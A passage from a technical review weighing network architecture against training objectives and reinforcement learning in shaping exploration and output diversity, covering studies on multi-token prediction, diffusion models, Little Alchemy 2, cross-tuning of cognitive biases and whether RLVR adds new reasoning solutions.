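The penalty test is a useful extreme case for comparing the effects of architecture and training. Without a bonus, all six network designs failed completely, so the choice of design made no difference. A change to the reward of less than one hundredth of a point per step had caused the conservative behaviour, and adding a bonus to the training signal removed it. Once the agents were exploring again, the network design determined how well they did.

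### Shares of the variance

Malegaonkar and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the differences among MysteryPath results into parts due to each factor and each combination of factors. The results came from the five designs with memory, trained with and without a bonus under all four reward schemes.

| Source of the differences in success | Share |
|---|---|
| Architecture | .274 |
| Bonus | .190 |
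| Reward scheme | .189 |
| Bonus combined with reward scheme | .156 |
| Architecture combined with bonus | .091 |
| Architecture combined with reward scheme | .042 |
| All three combined | .025 |

The remaining .03 or so comes from differences between seeds. The bonus and the reward scheme are both parts of training, so training alone accounts for .535, about twice as much as architecture alone. Another .158 involves both. Architecture's share is therefore between .27 and .43, depending on how much of that overlap is attributed to it.

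These percentages depend on which designs and rewards the researchers tested. RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did far better than the other three designs, and recalculating from the published averages without them cuts architecture's share to about 15%. If the researchers had tested only the penalty without a bonus, architecture would have had no share.

The shares also measure success rather than willingness to explore. In the penalty version with E3B, the GRU fell off the path 14 times per episode and GatedDeltaNet 7 times, yet GatedDeltaNet succeeded far more often. The GRU may have fallen more because it was more adventurous or because it kept forgetting which tiles were unsafe. The number of falls doesn't distinguish between testing a new tile and repeating an old mistake. The success rates also leave out random exploration, because the agent always took its most probable action during evaluation.

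### Separating exploration from learning

A better network might succeed because it explores more or because it learns more from the same experience. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate these explanations in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. They trained simulated robots to reach assigned positions using contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns which later states an action tends to lead to. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. It also changed how the robots moved. With 4 layers, a simulated humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there. A narrow network with 8 layers did better than much wider ones with 4, so the number of weights is not the main reason for the improvement.

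The researchers then trained three networks at once. A collector acted in the environment and stored its experience, and two learners, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that stored experience. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. Both had the same data, so the difference must come from how well they learned. When the collector was shallow, both learners did about equally badly because the data covered too little of the environment. Depth therefore improved both exploration and learning, and each depended on the other. Applying this method to the memory networks of Malegaonkar and colleagues could show whether RetNet with E3B finds more of the path or just remembers it better.

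Network structure might produce exploration even without a bonus or deliberate randomness. In *Depth and nonlinearity induce implicit exploration for RL* (2018), agents that always took the action with the highest estimated value learned several standard tasks at least as well as agents that sometimes acted at random. Further results in the paper suggest that the network's depth and nonlinearity were responsible. A plausible mechanism is that updating a deep network's estimate for one situation also shifts its estimates for others, so a different action may suddenly look best. The agent then tries new actions, but it doesn't choose them for what it could learn from them.

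But the effect of depth depends on the kind of training. When Wang and colleagues replaced the contrastive algorithm with three standard ones, going beyond 4 layers either didn't help or made the results worse. Even the contrastive method gained little from depth when the agents learned from fixed data sets that the researchers had not collected. This is hard to reconcile with the deep learner's success on the collector's data, although the tasks and data were different.

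## Comparing network designs and prediction objectives in language models

Researchers can pretrain two language models of different designs on exactly the same data, which they can't do with reinforcement learning agents. There is also a reason to expect the design to matter less here. Most language models train to reduce their cross-entropy. If $p$ holds the true probabilities of the next token and $q$ holds the model's, the cross-entropy is

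$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the model's errors, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. After pretraining, a design can therefore affect output diversity only through its errors, and two different designs that both learned perfectly would produce equally varied text at the same settings.

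The loss doesn't show the direction of those errors. Suppose 80% of the stories in a collection open with one phrase and 20% with another. A model that gives the two phrases probabilities of 90% and 10% has a loss 0.044 nats higher than a model that matches the collection, and so does a model that gives them two thirds and one third. The first model's openings are less varied than the collection's, while the second's are more varied. An investigator therefore has to measure variety directly.

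### Four tasks with a score for originality

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the prediction objective affects how varied and original a model's answers are. They used artificial tasks because it is hard to tell whether an answer is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

Sibling discovery uses five "parents" with 500 "children" each, all of them arbitrary symbols. Each training example lists two children of the same parent, followed by the parent, and the model has to produce new examples like these. It never sees the whole family tree, so it has to store the links in its weights. The researchers compare this to inventing a riddle about the shoes that spies wear, where the writer has to think of the punchline, "sneakers", first even though it comes last.

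In triangle discovery, the model has to name three points that all link to one another in a network of 999 points. A third of the training examples are triangles and the rest are single links. The other two tasks, circle construction and line construction, involve no stored facts. The model writes a scrambled list of links among nine points, which must form a closed circle or a line when put in order. Two lists with the same scrambling count as one answer even if the points have different labels.

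The score is the share of a model's answers that are valid, unseen in training and different from one another:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of different valid answers not in the training data}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

Suppose a model gives eight answers. Three are invalid, two are copies of training examples, and the other three are valid and new, but two of those are identical. That leaves two distinct answers that count, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. The score depends on originality as well as diversity, so a model that reproduced a thousand different training examples would score zero despite its very diverse output.

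### Changing only the objective

In next-token training, the model sees the correct earlier tokens of each example and predicts the next one. This makes the last token of a sibling example easy, because the parent is the one that the two visible children share. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the model learns this shortcut and therefore never learns to choose a parent first. Instead, it has to learn separately which children can follow which. There are 2,500 links between parents and children, but about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings. A training set of 50,000 examples contains each link about 40 times on average, but only 4% of the pairs.

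The alternative the researchers tested, called teacherless training, is a form of multi-token prediction. It replaces the earlier tokens of the answer with meaningless placeholders, and the model has to predict the whole answer at once. The shortcut doesn't work because the children are no longer in the model's input. They trained on a mixture of this objective and ordinary next-token prediction.

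The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a pretrained Google model with about two billion weights, using both next-token and multi-token training. Multi-token training scored higher on all four tasks, and nearly five times as high on sibling and triangle discovery. The researchers had picked a learning rate that favoured next-token training, and tuning it for multi-token training widened the gap.

This comparison isolates the effect of the training objective, because both versions use the same network and write their answers from left to right. However, Gemma had already been through ordinary next-token pretraining and only the fine-tuning objective changed, so the result doesn't show what multi-token pretraining would do. Network size also matters, since the gain from teacherless training was much smaller or absent in a GPT-2 model with 86 million weights.

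The shortcut is probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers removed it by putting the parent first in the sibling examples, next-token training improved, as they had predicted, but still scored far below multi-token training on the original order. They expect the gap to shrink with more training data, since a model that sees enough pairs of siblings doesn't need a plan.

Most of the difference in scores came from copying. Models with next-token training usually gave valid answers, but many of these were copied from the training data. Whether the multi-token models were also more diverse depends on when in training they are compared. On sibling discovery with the small GPT-2 model, the next-token version gave more distinct valid answers, counting copies, at every stage of training. When the researchers compared each version at its own best point, the multi-token version was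 also more diverse. These results are compatible because the next-token version scored best after 10,000 steps and the multi-token version after 40,000.

Multi-token prediction had only a slight effect on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and generated five summaries of each article. Because better summaries of an article tend to resemble one another, they compared models at equal quality. On one of two collections of articles, the larger multi-token models gave slightly more varied summaries. Smaller models showed no gain there, and results on the other collection were mixed. Summaries leave little room for invention, so this isn't a strong test, but it gives reason not to expect a fivefold effect outside the artificial tasks.

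### Randomness from the prompt

A trained network gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same prompt, so variety normally comes from drawing each token at random. Nagarajan and colleagues tried a different source of randomness, which they call seed-conditioning. They put an unrelated random string, usually ten capital letters, in front of each training example, then gave the trained model new strings to get new answers.

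With seed strings, Gemma gave varied and original answers even when it always chose the most probable token, and longer strings worked better. Without them, it scored almost zero on these tasks even with random sampling, because it kept producing the same few answers. The fivefold gains from multi-token training therefore come from models that also had seed strings.

When the researchers gave the multi-token model seed strings it had seen in training, it reproduced the training examples perfectly, but it still gave new answers to new strings. Multi-token training therefore does not seem to reduce copying simply by making memorising harder.

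The researchers say they don't understand why arbitrary seeds work. One explanation they suggest is that, without a seed, the probabilities for the first token have to cover every possible plan at once, and each later token has to fit the ones before it. A seed may let the network settle on one plan before it writes anything.

With GPT-2, seeds beat ordinary sampling on sibling and triangle discovery only because the software limited each draw to the 50 most probable tokens. With 2,500 children to choose from, that limit alone would exclude most valid answers, and changing the seed changes which 50 tokens are available. The limit doesn't explain the advantage on the other two tasks, which use fewer than 50 symbols, or with Gemma, which had no such limit. Seeds made no difference to the variety of news summaries and didn't help a diffusion model on sibling discovery.

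Seed-conditioning changes the training examples and the prompt, but not the architecture. A model that produces very repetitive output on these tasks can therefore still have a network capable of variety.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with a text in which every token is hidden and fills it in over many steps, often in no fixed order. Unlike an ordinary model, it is trained to recover hidden tokens, doesn't have to write from left to right, and has layers that normally use text on both sides of a position instead of only the earlier text.

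Nagarajan and colleagues compared a diffusion model of 90 million weights with the GPT-2 model of 86 million. The diffusion model scored up to five times as high, and models of about 400 million weights showed a similar pattern. The factor is about the same as in the Gemma result, but it can't be interpreted the same way, because here any of the three differences could be responsible. The gap also depended on how the researchers wrote each triangle. When they used three points instead of three links, all the small models did equally badly.

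*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) reports a similar comparison on ordinary text. Vicentino trained a next-token transformer and a diffusion transformer on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, with the same number of layers and training steps, and generated 1,000 samples from each.

| Measure | Next-token | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with a unique five-word opening | 3.3% | 93.4% |
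| Different two-word runs, as a share of all | .275 | .297 |
| Different four-word runs, as a share of all | .701 | .690 |
| Overlap in wording between samples (lower is more varied) | .341 | .334 |

The next-token model's openings are far less varied than the diffusion model's, with 99.8% of its samples beginning with "Once", but the rest of the text is about equally varied. Vicentino attributes the difference in openings to architecture, because a next-token model has to generate the first word before the rest, while a diffusion model can write the middle of a story before the beginning.

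The sampling settings are at least as plausible an explanation. Vicentino ran the next-token model at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p sampling at 0.9. Suppose the model gave "Once" a probability of 80% and divided the rest evenly among ten other words. The temperature would raise "Once" to 91%, and top-p would then remove every alternative. The diffusion model ran at a temperature that fell from 1.2 to 0.5, with a repetition penalty. It also had 32% more weights, and each model was trained only once.

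The varied openings may not be an achievement, either. "Once upon a time" is a normal way to start a children's story, and a model that matched the data would use it often. One of the published diffusion samples finishes one story and then starts another with "Once upon a time", which suggests the model was partly imitating passages that begin mid-story.

A better way to test the effect of writing order is to keep the trained model and change only the order. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) did this with diffusion models on reasoning problems. The model either filled in tokens in any order, starting with those it was most confident about, or wrote from left to right. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the problems it solved in free order were largely a subset of those it solved from left to right, and the added freedom made the results worse. Free order therefore doesn't automatically lead to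 broader exploration, although pass@k, which measures whether a model solves a problem within k attempts, is very different from a measure of variety in story openings.

The four comparisons change different things:

| Comparison | Network | Objective | Way of generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, next-token or multi-token (Nagarajan and colleagues) | same | changed | same |
| GPT-2 or diffusion (Nagarajan and colleagues) | changed | changed | changed |
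| Next-token or diffusion on stories (Vicentino) | changed | changed | changed |
| Diffusion in free or fixed order (*The Flexibility Trap*) | same | same | changed |

None of them changes the network alone.

### State-space models and mixtures of experts

Comparing state-space models with transformers better isolates the effect of architecture, because both can train on the same next-token objective and generate text in the same way. State-space models compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, as do most of the networks in the reinforcement learning experiments.

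Wang, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products*, trained a transformer and two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba-2, on about a million molecules written as strings of characters. They tried eight tokenizers, which divide the strings into tokens in different ways. Each model generated 100,000 strings at a temperature of 1. On average, 63.5% of the transformer's strings were valid molecules that were neither duplicates nor in the training data, compared with 62.2% for Mamba and 60.4% for Mamba-2. The averages varied much more by tokenizer, from 41.6% to 69.6%.

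Most of the tokenizer effect comes from invalid strings, which the worst tokenizer produced far more often. Among valid, unique molecules, the share that was new ranged from about 79% to 87% across tokenizers, and was 86% for the transformer and 83% for both state-space models. The transformer therefore produced a slightly higher share of new molecules, but the difference was smaller than the spread among tokenizers. Even this small difference may not be due to the architecture alone, because the researchers tuned each combination of model and tokenizer separately and the models varied in size.

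Memory could matter more for actions that depend on earlier results than it does for molecules. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) trained small transformers and Mamba-2 networks on bandit tasks, and both designs could succeed. In a version that required looking up past information by its content, transformers with a width of 8 to 16 were enough at every problem size, while Mamba-2 needed four times as much memory each time the problem size doubled. In another version, which depended on the position of earlier information, the smallest successful transformer stored 2.2 times as many numbers as the smallest successful Mamba-2. These results concern what a design can do at a given size, and a network with plenty of memory may still not use it to explore.

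Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, and several of the largest language models use this design. Comparisons with ordinary, or dense, networks tend to focus on prediction. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), one such network ended with a cross-entropy 0.035 nats below that of a dense one, averaged over two runs, and a standard mixture of experts did better still. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion and next-token models on carefully matched data. It found that diffusion models overtake next-token models in loss and on language tasks when data is scarce and computation plentiful. Neither result shows which model gives more varied answers.

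*E-MoE* (2026) compares dense and mixture-of-experts diffusion models, each with about 139 million weights active per token. It also measures the entropy of the words in each sample, because an automatic judge can overrate the fluency of repetitive text. Real sentences from the same source, which serve as a human baseline, had an entropy of 4.32 nats. More comparisons of this kind could adopt this check, but it measures variety only within each sample, so a model that wrote the same varied sentence every time would pass.

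Few studies compare language-model designs on matched data and also measure diversity or exploration. Most of those that do use small models trained on children's stories, molecules or artificial symbols. None tests several designs with several kinds of post-training, as Malegaonkar and colleagues did when they combined memory networks with bonuses and rewards. In their experiments, the design could have a large effect or none, depending on the rewards, so language-model designs that differ little after pretraining could still differ a lot after reinforcement learning. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of design, because they differ in too many other ways. There is currently no sound basis for estimating how much of a language model's exploratory or conservative behaviour comes from its architecture.

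### Little Alchemy 2 and the "thinking too fast" explanation

Some researchers have nevertheless blamed architecture for a lack of exploration. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested five language models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. They start with water, fire, earth and air, and can find 720 elements. Only about 1.3% of the possible combinations work, so random guessing soon fails. Each model played for 500 turns, with its past attempts listed in the prompt.

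| Player | Average number of elements discovered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The human figure comes from 29,493 players, but they played only 159 turns each on average, and nine in ten stopped before turn 500. The figure appears to include those who stopped early, which would make the models look better against humans than they should. This doesn't affect comparisons between the models.

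To find out how the players chose, the researchers estimated how strongly two quantities predicted their choices. The first, uncertainty, is higher for elements that a player has rarely used. After $T$ turns, for an element used $t_e$ times, it is

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{t_e + 1}}$$

After 100 turns, an unused element has an uncertainty of 2.15, and one used nine times has 0.68. The second quantity, empowerment, is the value of keeping options open. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so "human" is far more empowering. For a combination of elements $A$ and $B$, the empowerment is

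$$E_{A,B} = P(\text{success}) \sum_i P(\text{result is } i)\, E_i$$

where $E_i$ is the empowerment of element $i$. People used both quantities. The two Llama models and GPT-4o relied on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature increased the weight on uncertainty but not the weight on empowerment. At higher temperatures, the models repeated fewer old combinations, but most of the new ones they tried didn't work.

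Pan and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the Llama models. This is a small network that re-expresses the layer's activity as separate features. They looked for the features most closely related to uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choice. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, uncertainty was clearest at layer 2 and empowerment at layer 72, while the feature that best predicted the choice was at layer 1. They concluded that the model chooses before it has computed which options are empowering. In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, uncertainty was clearest at layer 7, choice at layer 15 and empowerment at layer 22.

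A model may make a choice at a different layer from the one where that choice is easiest to predict. Every layer contributes to the output, and a feature at layer 1 might predict the choice only because it reflects how often the model has used an element. The researchers' intervention also points to a later decision. When they switched off the empowerment feature in the 70B model, empowerment influenced its choices even less, so information from layer 72 must have been affecting them. When they switched off the uncertainty feature, most of the model's moves became invalid, so that feature evidently does more than guide exploration.

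Pan and colleagues suggest that the cause is autoregressive generation, in which a model writes one token after another, each based on the text so far. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also write one token at a time, and they found far more elements than the other models. Autoregressive generation therefore can't be enough to prevent exploration. Unlike the other models, these two were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing before they answer.

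A weaker version of the architectural explanation could still be right. A single pass through the layers may be too short to weigh up what each element could lead to. Written reasoning gets around this because each output token goes back into the first layer. On this view, the architecture limits what a model can work out in one pass, and training determines how well it uses many passes. GPT-4o reached 43 elements when prompted to reason step by step and avoid repeating itself, but the researchers did not count this as a significant improvement. The main experiments had only five runs per setting, so a moderate benefit would have been easy to miss.

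The study also can't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning training, because the models differ in size, data and developer. A fairer test would compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and pretraining but did not have the same reasoning training. Long reasoning also isn't always exploratory. Marjanovic et al. found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek-R1 tends to keep returning to problem framings it has already considered, which makes it harder to find new ones.

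## Finding what pretraining has already fixed

Pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning, so few researchers can pretrain the same network on several collections of text and compare the results. A cheaper approach is to fine-tune existing pretrained models in different ways and measure how much of their behaviour stays the same. This can show whether a habit was already fixed before post-training began, but it cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the pretraining data.

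### Cross-tuning

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses a method called cross-tuning, which fine-tunes two pretrained models separately on each of two instruction datasets (collections of example answers). If a behaviour comes from fine-tuning, models that share a dataset should behave alike. If it comes from the pretrained model, changing the dataset should make little difference.

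The pretrained models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers have published the weights and the training data. The researchers further trained each model on two datasets separately. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They trained each model on each dataset three times, which produced 12 models. Each of the three runs used a different random seed, which changed the order of the examples and the starting values of newly added weights.

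They tested these models for 32 cognitive biases, each by comparing answers to two versions of a prompt. In the test for anchoring, the model plays a manager who decides what share of some testing equipment to use for a new procedure. In one version, the model must first say whether the share should be more than 74%. If that raises its answer from 40% to 60%, the score is 20/60, or 0.33. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the answers shift in the same direction as people's typically do.

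Based on the published scores, changing only the seed produced an average standard deviation of between 0.08 and 0.13 for the four combinations, about as large as a typical score. Averages over three seeds were more informative, correlating at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions.

To compare the models overall, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and checked how well the points formed groups. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, $a$ is the average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is the average distance to those in the other group:

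$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average of $s$ is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the groups overlap completely. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretrained model, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction dataset, and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by pretrained model was statistically significant. In a finer comparison of 6,000 scores from individual scenarios, both groupings were significant and the gap between them was smaller, with averages of 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for instruction dataset.

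The pretrained model therefore mattered more than the dataset, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models built from different pretrained models were, on average, only 12% further apart than models built from the same one. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. That is fair as a comparison of the two causes, but most of the variation among models followed neither the pretrained model nor the dataset.

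### The biases closest to exploration

Four of the 32 biases concern risk, novelty or information. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more. Status quo bias is a preference for the current state, and information bias is a tendency to seek information that cannot affect the decision. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation over three seeds. It also includes belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, as an example of a clear effect of the pretrained model.

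| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −.20 ± .06 | −.23 ± .14 | .08 ± .02 | .10 ± .01 |
| Loss aversion | .19 ± .10 | −.09 ± .07 | .17 ± .14 | −.02 ± .03 |
| Certainty effect | .00 ± .16 | −.07 ± .08 | .07 ± .12 | .12 ± .13 |
| Status quo bias | −.23 ± .44 | .01 ± .03 | −.02 ± .05 | .19 ± .29 |
| Information bias | .05 ± .12 | −.05 ± .00 | .04 ± .39 | .45 ± .24 |

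Both pretrained models scored close to zero on belief bias. After fine-tuning, the bias was negative in every OLMo model and positive in every T5 model, whichever dataset the researchers used. The pretrained model determined the direction of the bias that fine-tuning brought out.

Loss aversion shows the opposite pattern. Every model trained on Tulu-2 scored higher than every model trained on Flan, and the choice of pretrained model made almost no difference. But the dataset may not reliably have this effect, because the OLMo developers' own version, also trained on Tulu-2, scored −0.02.

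The certainty effect seems to depend more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data, but the differences are about as large as the variation between seeds. For status quo bias, changing only the seed moved the score for OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 from −0.53, a strong preference for change, to 0.27. Information bias was high only in T5 fine-tuned on Flan, which might be an interaction between model and data or might be chance. The overall result for 32 biases therefore can't be assumed to hold for attitudes to risk and novelty, and the one clear pattern among these four biases points to the fine-tuning data.

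### What cross-tuning leaves mixed together

OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pretraining data. OLMo has a single stack of layers and learned to predict the next token. T5 has separate stacks for reading the input and writing the output, learned to fill in missing passages, and has about 50% more weights. Any of these differences could cause an effect that depends on which pretrained model was used. Itzhak and colleagues mention that pretraining the same architecture separately on several corpora would isolate the effect of the data, but they considered it too expensive.

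They also examined six models that other groups had trained from Llama 2 and Mistral on either the Tulu-2 or the ShareGPT dataset. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.014 for grouping by dataset. Llama 2 and Mistral have very similar designs, so this result makes it less likely that T5's unusual architecture explains the main result. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the pretrained models would occur by chance one time in ten.

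The fine-tuning method may also have favoured the pretrained model. To save computation, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million weights. $B$ and $A$ together have about 0.5 million at rank 64, the lowest the researchers tried, and 4.2 million at rank 512, the highest. The researchers also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

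These shortcuts seem to have weakened the effect of fine-tuning. The developers' version of T5 trained on Flan scored 0.86 for status quo bias and 0.50 for belief bias, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.19 and 0.10. A single released model might be an outlier, but on these two biases full fine-tuning moved T5 much further from its starting point. The Llama 2 and Mistral models avoid this problem because their developers adjusted all the weights.

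### Text from base models and the text they learned from

Even before fine-tuning, a model might be more repetitive than its training data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested this with OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They took short passages from each model's training data, gave the model the first three to five tokens, and compared the next few tokens it generated with those in the passage.

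Their measure is closely related to the Vendi score. It takes the entropy of the similarities among whole passages and subtracts the entropy of the similarities among their openings, which leaves the variety that the continuations add. The results for 20,000 passages, converted to an effective number, were as follows.

| Model | Training text | Model's own probabilities | Top-p at 0.9 | Always the most probable token |
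|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 287.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 232.2 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 229.6 | 179.4 |

Even with no change to the model's probabilities, the generated text was 8% to 12% less varied than the training text. It also had fewer distinct two-word phrases. Wu and Farnia also found gaps in variety with larger models, longer texts and image generators.

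There is a good theoretical reason to expect the opposite. A language model's last layer gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the probability $q_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. If training has converged, multiplying all the scores by a common factor can't lower the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to that factor to zero gives

$$\sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i q_i z_i$$

on average over the training text, where $p$ holds the true probabilities. Since $\ln q_i$ is just $z_i$ minus a constant that is the same for every token, the average of $\ln q_i$ must also be the same under $p$ and $q$. The model's entropy is therefore equal to its cross-entropy loss. That loss is never lower than the entropy of the text, so neither, on average, is the model's next-token entropy. A model can still be too narrow after some prompts, but across its training data its errors make it too uncertain. Zucchet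 and Linderman (2026), who derived this result in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, found that it held closely for OLMo 2 and Pythia models, even though developers usually stop pretraining before full convergence.

Longer outputs widen the gap. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models with up to 72 billion weights continue articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy per token rose as the models wrote, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. This is probably because one odd token makes the next harder to predict, so errors accumulate. On ordinary text, larger models were hardly better at avoiding this. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, but by too much in some large models.

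These results don't strictly contradict Wu and Farnia's, because token entropy and the similarity of finished passages are different quantities. A model could be too uncertain about individual words and still return to the same subjects. But Wu and Farnia's measure also gives odd results. For 16-token continuations of real text in the GPT-Neo tests, it rose from 457 to 514 as the prompt grew from 8 tokens to 32, although more context should make what follows easier to predict. The gap between real and generated text shrank from 8% to under 2% over the same range, so very short prompts may account for much of the gap. The evidence doesn't yet establish that pretraining alone makes a model's output narrower than its data.

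### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can only reinforce correct solutions that the model already sometimes produces. Researchers disagree about whether this training can enable a model to solve problems its base model could not.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that in practice reinforcement learning does not give models new reasoning abilities. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, the trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. On a set of competition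 problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. The pattern was similar on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Lower entropy doesn't fully explain it either. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its results improved slightly, but it still fell behind the base model.

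Another comparison shows that the architecture was not the limit. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate the written reasoning of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model did better than the base model however many attempts each was given. The same network could therefore learn solutions from another model's reasoning that its own pretraining had not made available.

A base model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Yue and colleagues also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which can exclude rare solutions altogether. It may have excluded more from the trained models, because their probabilities were more concentrated.

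Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can solve. Much of the work published in 2026 is about why the results conflict.

### Gains hidden by larger losses

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can make real gains even while its pass@256 falls. In training, the model made eight attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds on one attempt in eight is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. The extra training can still make the model's answers more alike, and the model may then lose rare solutions to other problems.

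In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The run lasted only 140 updates, so it doesn't test the prolonged training that *ProRL* recommends.

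Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. But because every attempt had failed, these updates only penalised mistakes and never rewarded a correct solution. This would shift probability towards alternatives the model had rarely tried, including correct ones that the base model might have found with more attempts. The experiment shows that the usual decline is avoidable, but not whether the base model could already have found the additional solutions.

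Their full method, which concentrates training on such problems, matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks. On the fourth, a competition with 30 problems, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. All of these results come from 7-billion-weight models and a single training set. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2026)* makes the related point that in standard training, the model learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning. The popular algorithm GRPO, for example, scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem, so a group of eight failed attempts provides no learning signal.

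When training improves a model on some problems, losses on others may be hard to avoid. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of strategies that it applies to many problems. Suppose 90% of problems can be solved only with strategy A and 10% only with strategy B, and the base model uses each strategy half of the time. If training raises the use of A to 90%, accuracy on a single attempt rises from 50% to 82%, but success on the problems that need B falls from 50% to 10%. With 16 attempts, the base model solves practically every problem and the trained model about 98%. The paper proves that when strategies are specialised in this way, any update that improves average accuracy must make the model worse at some problem. But the proof assumes that training changes only how often the model uses its existing strategies, so it doesn't show whether training can create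 new ones.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* finds the losses in problems that the base model solves only occasionally, since there is little to lose on problems it never solves. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings to a primacy bias, in which early training has too much influence. These explanations are compatible, because solutions that happen to be common at the start receive the most reinforcement.

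### New solutions from familiar steps

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it couldn't solve the whole problem.

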